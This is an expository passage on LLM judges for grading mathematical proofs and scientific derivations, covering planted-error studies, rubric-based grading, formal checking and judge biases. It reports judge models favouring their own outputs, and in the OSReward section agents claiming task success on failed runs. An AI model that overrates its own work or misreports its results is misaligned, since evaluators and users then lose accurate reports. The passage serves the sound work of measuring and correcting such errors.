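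Checking the six-step derivation one step at a time shows that step 2 is the first invalid step and step 3 contains a separate error. The tester still needs a rule for partial credit. Counting only the steps before the first error gives 1 out of 6. Counting every correct step that doesn't rest on an error gives 2 out of 6, for steps 1 and 4. Judging each step as if the earlier ones were true, as in a rubric that credits carried errors, gives 4 out of 6. A user who needs a valid derivation should give this one no credit.

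The dependence between steps can be written as a formula. Let vᵢ be 1 if step i is correct whenever the steps it uses are correct, and 0 otherwise. Let Dᵢ be the set of earlier steps that step i uses. Then step i is sound if sᵢ = 1, where

sᵢ = vᵢ × (the product of sⱼ over all j in Dᵢ)

A derivation holds only if its last step is sound. In the example, v₆ is 1 but s₆ is 0. Testers can make the dependencies between steps easier to follow by asking candidates to number each step and list the earlier steps it uses.

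Checking more steps also makes a false alarm more likely. If a judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging each valid step, it will report an error in about 33% of correct 20-step derivations (1 − 0.98²⁰).

### Right answers with wrong steps

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, sampled about 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and had a judge check every step. The judge treated the earlier steps as correct, so it counted only new errors. Of the 388 solutions with a correct final answer, 194 contained at least one wrong step. In the solutions with a wrong final answer, half the steps were correct.

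Some of the flagged steps may be false alarms. The solutions with correct answers had about five steps each, so a judge that wrongly flagged 2% of valid steps would find an error in about 10% of sound solutions, which is too few to explain a rate of one half. Stronger models do better, with a rate of 16% in the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues.

A proof can also be invalid because it leaves something out. One problem in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) asks for every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 tried functions of the form g(x) = ax + b, found g(x) = 5x, and declared it the only solution. That answer is right, but most of the problem is proving that g must have this form, and o3 never did. According to Luong and colleagues, the proof would get little or no credit in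 a competition.

Research mathematics shows a similar difference between final answers and full arguments. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) contains 77 problems from working mathematicians, including 23 open research questions. Each problem's author grades the proofs from 0 to 3 without knowing which model wrote them. GPT-5.4 produced a complete solution for 49% of the problems and scored 75% on the related short-answer questions. Only some problems have short-answer questions, so the two scores are only roughly comparable.

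### IMO-Bench and its automatic grader

Luong and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, built IMO-Bench around problems like those of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students. It has 400 short-answer problems, 60 proof problems and 1,000 proofs graded by experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the short answers by answer matching and agreed with human graders on 791 of 800.

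The same model grades the proofs, using a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem. It gives 7 points for a correct proof, 6 for an almost correct one, 1 for partial progress and 0 for an incorrect proof. The experts could give any whole number from 0 to 7.

Across 14 public models, the automatic grader's average scores correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones. Across 170 internal systems from Google's own IMO project, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87. It was probably lower because the internal systems were closer together in ability. The experts gave the public models scores ranging from 3% to 66% on the advanced problems, and correlation is high when real differences are much larger than the grading errors.

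These correlations compare averages over 30 problems, which hide most errors on single proofs. Suppose a grader's errors on single proofs are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points out of 7. About a third of its grades are off by more than 2 points, but the error in an average of 30 grades has a standard deviation of only 2/√30, or 0.37 points, about 5% of the scale. Errors this small would rarely change the order of models whose scores run from 3% to 66%.

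Luong and colleagues also compared the grades on each of the 840 solutions that the 14 models wrote to the 60 problems. The automatic grader and the experts most often disagreed about whether a solution was incorrect or made partial progress. Those two labels are 1 point apart on the grader's scale, and mistakes in opposite directions cancel, so these disagreements barely change a model's average score. But a developer who used the grader to find failed proofs that contain a useful idea would still get many wrong answers.

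Some errors were much larger. One solution started from two true statements, x + y + z + t ≥ 4(xyzt)^¼ and 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt, and concluded that 8(xyzt)^¼ ≥ xyzt. This step infers B ≥ C from A ≥ B and A ≥ C, which is invalid. The experts gave the proof 0, but the automatic grader accepted the step. Another solution, a geometry proof, took an unusual route and left out one condition in a key lemma. An expert gave it 6 because the condition was easy to supply, while the automatic grader gave it 0. If a grader gave the first proof 6 and the second 0, its average would match the experts' average of 3, even though each score was off by 6 points.

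Models do far worse when they grade single proofs without a reference solution or guidelines. On the 1,000 graded proofs, spread roughly evenly over the four labels, the best model, o3, chose the right label 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Luong and colleagues recommend using the automatic grader alongside human checks, and they used expert grading for all their main proof results.

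### Proofs with planted errors

Most studies of proof grading use whatever mistakes models happen to make, so the researchers can't control which errors the judge faces. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) added errors to correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), choosing errors that should lose specific points under the official 7-point marking schemes. The 48 resulting solutions contained 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors, 8 computational slips and 6 incomplete justifications.

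Two experts graded every solution separately and then agreed on a final grade. Their separate grades differed by 0.62 points on average and had a weighted kappa of 0.76. Ospanov and colleagues then tested 20 judges, counting a model with and without reasoning as two judges. The table gives results, averaged over 16 gradings of each proof, for the 13 judges that graded both with and without the reference solution and marking scheme. Bias is how many points too high (+) or too low (−) a judge's grades were on average.

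| Judge | Weighted kappa with reference and scheme | Bias | Weighted kappa without | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning | 0.69 | −0.67 | 0.42 | −1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | +0.44 | 0.43 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 0.65 | +0.23 | 0.52 | −0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | +0.98 | 0.48 | −0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 0.55 | +1.17 | 0.40 | −0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.49 | +1.33 | 0.39 | +1.56 |
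| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | 0.46 | +1.31 | 0.35 | −0.40 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.43 | +1.50 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.32 | +1.83 | 0.48 | −0.10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.31 | +1.92 | 0.43 | −0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 0.29 | +2.08 | 0.06 | −2.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | +2.92 | 0.28 | +1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.06 | 0.03 | +0.81 |

With the reference and scheme, two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.48 and 0.54, and Qwen3.5-9B reached 0.31. Two Prometheus models, built specifically for judging, reached at most 0.05. In single gradings, DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 0.59 and DeepSeek V4 Flash without reasoning averaged 0.23.

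No judge matched the experts' 0.76. With 48 solutions, the gap between that and the best judge's 0.69 could be chance, but that judge's grades were off by 1.25 points on average, twice the difference between the experts. The comparison also slightly favors the judges, because they were measured against the grade the experts had agreed on together, and each expert's own grades would be closer to that grade than to the other expert's. Stronger models have come out since, so the ranking matters less than the kinds of mistakes the judges made.

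Planted errors seem to be much harder to catch than natural ones. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B had a weighted kappa of 0.02 on the damaged USAMO solutions but 0.70 on ProofBench, a set of competition proofs that models wrote and experts graded. A damaged solution keeps the structure and vocabulary of a correct proof, while a model that can't solve a problem often writes a proof with more obvious signs of failure. A judge that grades ordinary failed proofs well may therefore miss a subtle error in a proof that otherwise looks expert.

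### Which errors the judges missed

The most serious failures occurred when the judge ignored how steps depend on one another. In one USAMO problem, several people share a circle of cupcakes. The correct proof connects each person to whole segments of the circle and then applies Hall's theorem, which states when everyone can be matched with something acceptable. A damaged version connected people to single cupcakes instead, so the theorem no longer proved anything useful. Gemini 3 Pro Preview deducted points for the wrong definition but gave full credit for the steps built on it. Its 16 grades averaged 5.25, while the experts gave the damaged proof 0.

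Judges also excused real errors as typos. In a proof about sums of powers of binomial coefficients, the planted error shifted an index by one, which broke the induction. Gemini 3 Pro Preview identified the shift in one of its gradings but called it a typo. It gave the proof 7 points all 16 times, while the experts gave it 5.

The marking scheme made some weaker judges less accurate. Experts gave one solution to the cupcake problem 0 points. Without the scheme, Kimi K2.5 gave it an average of 0.69 points and listed six major faults, including the wrong definition. With the scheme, it gave the same solution 7 points every time. In another proof, which the experts gave 1 point, GPT-5 mini described an inequality as "asserted without clear derivation" without the scheme and as "clear and valid" with it.

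Ospanov and colleagues attribute this to surface matching. A marking scheme lists the ideas in the correct proof, and a damaged proof still mentions all of them, so a weak judge gives credit for each one. Without a scheme, the judge has to read the argument as a whole. To get both benefits, a tester could try having the judge list the errors before it sees the scheme. The instructions should also tell the judge not to give credit for a criterion if the relevant part of the proof relies on a step already marked wrong, unless the scheme allows credit for correct work that follows from an earlier error.

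### Reference solutions and multi-stage grading

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *REFGRADER*, split grading into five calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro:

1. Sort a collection of correct solutions into groups by approach.
2. Find the group that is closest to the candidate's proof.
3. Break a solution from that group into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. Divide 7 points among them to make a rubric.
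5. Look for errors and contradictions in the candidate's proof, then grade it with the rubric.

Because the rubric follows the candidate's approach, it is less likely to penalize an unusual but valid solution. The first, third and fourth calls don't depend on the candidate's proof, so a tester can save their results and make only two calls for each new proof.

Mahdavi and colleagues tested the method on solutions from MathArena, a project in which human judges grade models' solutions to problems from new competitions, and on 90 solutions to problems from IMO shortlists. The table shows the weighted kappa between the method's grades and the human grades.

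| Method | MathArena | IMO shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| One call, no reference solution | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Matching reference solution, no rubric | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Reference solution and rubric | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Same, with more points for ideas that are harder to find | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Same, with points for intermediate results reached | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Most of the gain on MathArena came from the rubric rather than the reference solution. The single call was off by 2.32 points on average, whereas giving every proof the average grade would have been off by 1.87. The single call almost never gave less than 3 points, even to proofs that made no progress. But it separated complete proofs from incomplete ones quite well, so it may be good enough if the tester only needs a pass or fail.

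Combining the two weighting schemes lowered the kappa to 0.68 and 0.64, so a more elaborate rubric isn't always better. The method also needs a good supply of correct solutions. Mahdavi and colleagues took theirs from an online forum for Olympiad problems, but no similar source exists for a new research question.

### Repeated grading and the bandit method

Grading a proof several times helps only if the judge's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. Gemini 2.5 Flash's mistakes did vary, and averaging 16 gradings raised its weighted kappa on the planted errors from 0.59 to 0.68. Gemini 3 Pro Preview returned the same grade all 16 times on 38 of the 48 solutions, and a majority vote left its kappa at 0.45. Mahdavi and colleagues likewise found no consistent gain from repeating and averaging, except in one version of their method. Ospanov and colleagues used a setting that keeps a model's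 output nearly constant, and repeated grading might help more if the output were more random.

Their own method forces the judge to consider grades it would not have chosen. It first asks the model to write the best possible case for each grade from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how fair these cases are, from 1 to 5, with a budget of 16 ratings. Dividing a limited number of trials among options of unknown value is called a multi-armed bandit problem, and a standard rule decides which case to rate next. After one rating for each grade, the rule picks the grade g with the highest value of

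average rating of g + c × √(2 ln t / N)

where ratings are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, t is the number of the current round and N is how often the model has already rated the case for g. The first term favours grades that have done well so far, and the second favours grades with few ratings. The constant c, set to 0.25, controls the balance between them.

Ospanov and colleagues compared this with a majority vote over 16 gradings that used an earlier proof-grading prompt called ProofGrader. Weighted kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.27 to 0.35 for Kimi K2.5. It stayed at 0.66 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, for which averaging the grades had given 0.69. The mean improvement over the four judges was 26.4%.

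On the cupcake proof, the case for 0 points was that applying a valid theorem to an invalid graph proves nothing, and the method chose that grade. The binomial proof is less convincing evidence. The cases for 5 and 7 points tied for the top rating, and the method chose 5 only because it breaks ties in favour of the lower grade. That rule helps when judges are too generous but would hurt with strict ones. Ospanov and colleagues also tried five values of c on the same 48 solutions and chose one, so the gains may be smaller on new proofs. The method takes 24 calls per proof and requires a reference solution and marking scheme.

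Judges can also be trained. Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in solutions from four competitions and trained Qwen3.5-9B on the results. Its weighted kappa on the human-made set rose from 0.02 to 0.35, or to 0.23 when they left all USAMO 2025 problems out of the training data. On ProofBench it rose from 0.70 to 0.79. The trained model was still much worse on planted errors than the best untrained judges.

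### Locating the error

A tester who wants to know where candidates go wrong needs the judge to identify the right step as well as the right grade. Xie and colleagues needed this for training, because they reward a model for each good step instead of scoring the whole solution once. Their judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, determines whether a solution meets each criterion and which numbered step the criterion belongs to.

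Two of the researchers checked the judge's verdicts on 664 criteria from 100 solutions. They agreed with the judge on whether a criterion was met 89.3% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. When both the judge and the researchers named a specific step, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time. Rerunning the judge on ten solutions gave the same verdict on a criterion 98.3% of the time, so repeated runs would remove few of its disagreements with the researchers.

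Some disagreement about steps is probably unavoidable. In the disc example, one grader might assign the missing ½ to step 2, where the formula appears, and another to step 5, where it affects the result. Experts also disagree on such details. Mathematicians who graded the same IMProofBench answers agreed on about 90% of the overall scores, but less often on what kind of error a proof contained or whether it showed real insight. A judge's step labels are useful for finding common faults across hundreds of answers, but an expert should confirm the location of an error before anyone relies on an individual label.

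### Formal proof checking

Mathematicians can avoid judge errors by writing a proof in a formal language such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle. They state the theorem and every step in code, and a small program called a kernel checks that each step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier results by fixed rules. If one step fails, the kernel rejects the proof, no matter how confident or elegant the text is or which model wrote it. Proof checkers verified several of the major mathematical results that AI systems produced in autumn 2026.

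A formal proof check covers only the statement as entered, so a person still has to confirm that it means the same as the original question. A rejected proof gets no partial credit, even though the rejection may mean only that the author skipped a detail that any mathematician would accept without proof. Mahdavi and colleagues also note that formal proofs are scarce and harder for people to read.

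A proof checker can't fully verify most scientific arguments, because they aren't purely deductive. For the satellite in the previous section, it could confirm that the formula for height loss follows from constant air density and a small change in height, but not that the density value is correct or that treating density as constant is accurate enough. Physicists also drop small terms without proving a bound on the resulting error, which a formal proof would require. Chemists and biologists often conclude that one mechanism is the most likely explanation of the evidence, and no fixed rule of logic leads from the data to that conclusion.

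Software can still check the purely mathematical parts of a derivation. In the disc example, a computer algebra program can confirm that steps 5 and 6 follow from the first four. The judge then only has to check energy conservation, the kinetic energy formula, the moment of inertia and the no-slip condition. Both errors are among those four claims, and the judge can compare each claim with a textbook.

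## Testing the judge for bias

A judge is biased if its errors consistently favour one kind of answer, such as long answers or its own. Grading the same answers twice won't reveal this, because a biased judge can repeat its mistakes. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost the same verdicts on every run but had the strongest preference for answers in one position. A better test is to change one feature that shouldn't matter, keep everything else fixed and check whether the verdict changes.

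| Bias | What the judge does | When answers are scored one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Favours an answer because of its place in the prompt | Disappears, though the order of the score options can still matter |
| Length | Favours longer answers even if the extra words add nothing | Remains |
| Style and tone | Favours certain formatting or a confident manner | Remains |
| Leniency | Passes too many wrong answers, whoever wrote them | Remains, whereas in pairwise comparison it largely cancels out |
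| Self-preference | Overrates its own answers, or its family's, more than others' | Weaker than in pairwise comparison, but remains |

### Position

Position bias affects pairwise comparison and any task in which the judge ranks a list. Showing the judge each pair in both orders tests for it. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs this way, and in 80 of them the same answer wins both times. In 15, the judge picks whichever answer comes first, and in 5 whichever comes second. Its choice changes with the order in 20 of the 100 pairs, so its flip rate is 20%. Over the 200 showings it chose the first answer 110 times, or 55%, so it leans towards the first position by 5 points. The flip rate includes close calls that could have gone either way, while the lean measures only the systematic preference for one position.

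On MT-Bench answers, Norman and colleagues measured position biases from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer judges were not always less biased. Claude Opus 4.6 had a bias of 0.4 points, while GPT-5.4 had a bias of 8.3. The bias also depends on the material being judged. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs of news summaries on which its verdict depended on the order. In 794 of those pairs it chose whichever summary appeared second both times, and in one pair it chose whichever appeared first both times.

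Judges are most likely to change their verdict when the order of the answers is swapped if neither answer is clearly better. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot replies containing advertisements, eight judges changed 31% of their verdicts on average after a swap. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the strongest judges still changed 12% to 15% of their verdicts on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is objectively better.

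Judging every pair in both orders, and recording a tie when the verdicts conflict, removes position bias but doubles the number of judgments. Soumik (2026), in another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, found that this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human votes by 4.7 points on 400 MT-Bench pairs. Adding a rubric and step-by-step reasoning brought the gain to 7.5 points for that judge and 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

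When a judge scores answers one at a time, no answer is shown ahead of another, but the judge still has to pick a score from a list. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), judges favour scores in certain positions on that list, and the favoured positions vary by judge. Rotating the list so that each score appears equally often in each position cancels the effect. This improved agreement with people in 8 of 12 comparisons, mostly for the judges with the strongest bias.

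### Length

Length bias can affect any grading in which the judge reads the whole answer. A tester can check for it by padding answers without adding content. The test should also include some answers with a part removed, because a good judge should prefer a complete answer to a truncated one.

Soumik gave five judges 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The correct verdict was a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer slightly more often, at −0.12. All five chose a complete answer over a truncated one at least 88% of the time.

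Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They correlated verdicts with the difference in length between ordinary answers, and no correlation reached 0.011. Pairs in which one answer is a padded version of the other are a better test, because ordinary answers differ in quality as well as length.

The same problem makes it hard to interpret a preference for long answers in real data. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight judges rank eight answers to each of 620 clinical questions. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher, but the longer answers may have contained more useful detail. In materials science, *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found correlations of at most 0.15 between length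 and score. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the smaller models, but the extra length didn't raise their scores.

One way to correct pairwise tests for length bias is the length-controlled win rate. The tester fits a statistical model that predicts each verdict from the two candidates and the difference in length between their answers, then recalculates the win rate with the length term removed. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reports that this makes padding less effective and brings the results closer to Chatbot Arena's human rankings. The correction is riskier for derivations, since one may be longer because it includes a step the other skipped. For derivations, it is safer to set a word limit in the question or use a rubric that gives points only for specific content.

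### Style and confident tone

Formatting had a larger effect than length or position in Soumik's tests. The judges compared two versions of the same content, one in markdown, with features such as headings and bullet points, and one in plain prose. On the same scale from −1 to +1, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured markdown by 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B by 0.40 and GPT-4o by 0.10. Markdown can make text easier to read, so two people also judged 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

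The simplest remedy for formatting bias is to convert all answers to plain text before judging, keeping formatting only for equations and tables. Grading a sample of answers before and after conversion shows how much the formatting affected the scores.

A confident tone can make a wrong answer look right. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. The judges saw screenshots and the agent's own account of its work but relied far more on the account, so they tended to miss failed runs that ended with a claim of success. To test this in science, an expert can write confident and hedged versions of 100 wrong answers. If the judge accepts 20 of the confident versions and 12 of the hedged ones, confidence adds 8 percentage points to its false-positive rate. Cutting closing claims of success before grading removes part of the cue, as does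 requiring the judge to quote evidence for each criterion it marks as met.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that content unrelated to correctness can sway both judge models and people.

### Leniency

A lenient judge marks answers too high, whoever wrote them. In a pairwise comparison both answers benefit, so the winner usually stays the same. Leniency therefore matters most when the judge passes or scores answers individually. To measure leniency, the tester has the judge grade answers known to be right or wrong, then calculates its sensitivity and specificity.

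Judges differ widely in how strictly they score. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), which scores chatbots for psychological safety, the mean score was 4.56 from Gemini, 4.05 from GPT-5 and 3.67 from Claude. Among the 12 models in *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), those whose own answers ranked higher tended to give lower scores (r = −0.685), but this doesn't prove that the stricter judges were more accurate.

Model judges seem to be severely lenient toward research proposals. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Qwen3.5-35B-A3B recognized 92.5% of the sound proposals but only 19% of the unsound ones. The training that makes chat models agreeable does not seem to explain this, because the 19% comes from the version without that training, and the trained version did almost exactly the same. A harsher prompt led judges to approve fewer unsound proposals but also to reject more sound ones.

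Showing a judge graded examples can work better than telling it to be strict. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026) gave four graded examples to models judging edited charts. Specificity rose from 64% to 84% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 70% to 83% for GPT-5.2, but stayed at about 32% for LLaVA-Critic-R1, a model built for judging. A tester who tries this should also measure sensitivity, in case the judge has only become harsher.

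*YESciEval* (D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch, 2025) studied leniency in grading scientific answers, which the researchers call optimism bias. Four open models wrote short syntheses of research abstracts for 348 questions from 33 fields and 73 biomedical questions. The same models then scored them from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including correctness, completeness and readability. The researchers also altered each synthesis in ways that should lower particular scores. For correctness, they added a sentence from a related synthesis as a subtle attack and unrelated sports news as an extreme one.

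The smallest judge, Llama 3.1 8B, still gave correctness scores above 4 to syntheses that contained sports news. Training it on the four judges' scores for undamaged syntheses made it even more generous, while further training on damaged ones alone made it too harsh. Training on a mixture of both worked best. The judge trained this way gave about 1 to extremely damaged syntheses and about 3 to subtly damaged ones, and still scored undamaged ones fairly high.

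These results show that training can teach a small judge to penalize particular kinds of damage, but not that it would notice a wrong physical mechanism or a misread result. D'Souza and colleagues chose the target scores themselves, used the same kinds of damage in training and testing, and had no expert grades for comparison.

### Measuring self-preference

Counting how often a judge prefers its own answers can't show self-preference bias, because those answers may be better. If a judge's own answers are right 80% of the time and a rival's 60%, the judge will favour its own more often even if it grades perfectly. The tester has to know from an independent source which answers are wrong, and then check whether the judge marks its own wrong answers as correct more often than other models' wrong answers.

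Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, turn this into a ratio:

self-preference ratio = false-positive rate on the judge's own outputs / average false-positive rate on unrelated models' outputs

A false positive here is a criterion that the output fails but the judge marks as met. Suppose the judge's own outputs fail 20 criteria and it marks 6 of them as met, a rate of 30%. It also marks as met 5 of the 50 criteria that one unrelated model fails (10%) and 8 of the 40 that another fails (20%). The average rate for unrelated models is 15%, so the judge's rate on its own outputs is twice as high, a ratio of 2. A judge that wrongly passes 30% of every model's failed criteria is lenient, but its ratio is 1. Models from the judge's own family don't count as unrelated, and a second version of the ratio measures favouritism towards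 them.

Pombal and colleagues used twelve models as both candidates and judges on two benchmarks where a program can check every criterion. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". From LiveCodeBench they took 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests, and the judge had to predict from the code whether it would pass each test. These criteria leave no room for taste. On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On LiveCodeBench the bias was much clearer:

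| Judge | Correct verdicts | False positives on own outputs | False positives on unrelated outputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 67% | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77% | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17 |
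| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

### Why an accurate judge can have a large ratio

GPT-5 is the most accurate judge in the table but also has the largest ratio. Its own programs failed only 337 tests, and it wrongly passed 128 of them. Those 128 mistakes are about 0.2% of its roughly 68,000 verdicts, so they barely affect its accuracy. GPT-5 also made very few mistakes on unrelated models' failures, which raises the ratio by making its denominator tiny.

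A ratio of 20 also makes the effect on the score seem larger than it is. If GPT-5 recognized all its passing code, the 128 false positives would raise its pass rate by 2.3 points, from 94.1% to 96.3%. Llama 4 Scout's ratio is only 1.17, but it wrongly passed 2,300 of its own 2,905 failures. Testers should report both rates along with the ratio, especially since unequal error rates can change a ranking.

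GPT-5's failures might be harder to spot because a model that is good at programming makes subtler mistakes. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping outputs by how often all twelve judges graded them correctly. GPT-5's ratio was 13.7 and 14.7 in the two hardest of the four groups they report and 7.4 in the next. In the easiest group, it had no false positives on its own outputs. They also compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both models' programs had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. Difficulty seems to explain part of the original ratio of 20, but much of it remains. Even this control is imperfect, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons.

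More reasoning didn't reduce the bias. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low reasoning effort and 1.60 at high effort, a difference well within the margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more accurate with explicit reasoning settings, but its ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6. A model's ability to recognize its own outputs may contribute to the bias. On LiveCodeBench, the nine open models had a combined ratio of 1.88 on outputs they correctly identified as their own and 0.72 on those they didn't recognize.

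### Judges without self-preference and the effect on HealthBench

Several judges, including Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 235B, showed no clear self-preference on LiveCodeBench, but none of them was a good judge. Gemma 3 12B passed about 60% of incorrect solutions, whether its own or other models'. Qwen 3 235B rarely passed incorrect solutions, but only 65% of its verdicts were right, so it must have rejected a lot of working code.

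Which judges have low ratios also depends on the benchmark. HealthBench contains 5,000 medical conversations and more than 48,000 criteria, many of them subjective. Both Llama 4 models favoured their own outputs on LiveCodeBench but were harder on them on HealthBench, with ratios of 0.71 and 0.80. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio dropped from 1.78 to 0.93. Gemma 3 12B was the closest to neutral overall, with no ratio above 1.03 on any of the three benchmarks.

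No program can check HealthBench answers, so Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five judges from different model families as the reference. To measure how much bias changed the scores, they subtracted the reference score for each model from the judge's score, then subtracted the judge's average difference across all models to remove its general leniency. Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 extra points out of 100, and GPT-5 gave itself 4.6. Gemma 3 12B scored itself about 2 points too low.

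The five reference judges come from the same model families as the judges they check, which probably hides some of the bias. When each judge's own family was left out of the vote, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's rose from 1.54 to 1.67. GPT-oss-120B had therefore seemed neutral only because its family was part of the reference. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals, and slightly stronger on criteria that describe a fault to be penalized. Rubric writers can reduce it by replacing such criteria with ones that are easier to check, or by dropping those on which judges often disagree.

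Pairwise comparison produced much more self-preference than rubrics on IFEval, perhaps because the judge sees its own answer next to another model's. Asking for a single overall score produced about as much self-preference as using a rubric. Scoring answers one at a time therefore reduces self-preference but does not eliminate it.

### Self-preference in medical answers

Ansari and colleagues tested newer judges on 620 real questions from physicians. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered the questions. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. The researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank from the seven other judges. For example, if a judge ranks its own answer 2nd and the others rank it 4.5 on average, the self-preference is 2.5 places.

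| Judge | Self-preference in places | Share of rivals it ranked below its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% |

On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. On 200 simulated consultations, the gap was 0.53 to 0.62 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. The Qwen judges usually ranked their own answers near the bottom, but still not as low as the other judges did. *YESciEval* concluded that none of its four judges favoured itself, because all of them preferred Qwen's answers. The Qwen rankings weaken that conclusion, since they show that a judge can overrate its own answer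 without putting it first.

The measure also limits how much bias a strong model can show. The other judges already ranked Claude Opus 5 at about 2.0 on average, so it could gain at most about one place by ranking itself first. Its gain of 0.97 places is close to that maximum, so the result doesn't show that it is less biased than Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Hiding who wrote each answer made little difference to self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names for 200 questions, self-preference fell by 0.09 places. Removing the rubric on 100 questions left the average at 1.26. The judges were probably responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning, which remains when the names are hidden.

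As in the study by Pombal and colleagues, OpenAI's judges showed the most self-preference, judges favoured their families as well as themselves, and a rubric didn't solve the problem. The main difference is that all eight medical judges favoured themselves, while several judges in the earlier study didn't. Ranking may explain this, because it puts a judge's answer in direct competition with others. The scores from the same medical judgments look more mixed. Claude Opus 5 and Qwen 3.8 27B gave their own answers about the same scores as the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point scale, even though it ranked them highly. In *aipsy-judge*, GPT-5 and Claude also scored their own replies slightly lower than the other judges did.

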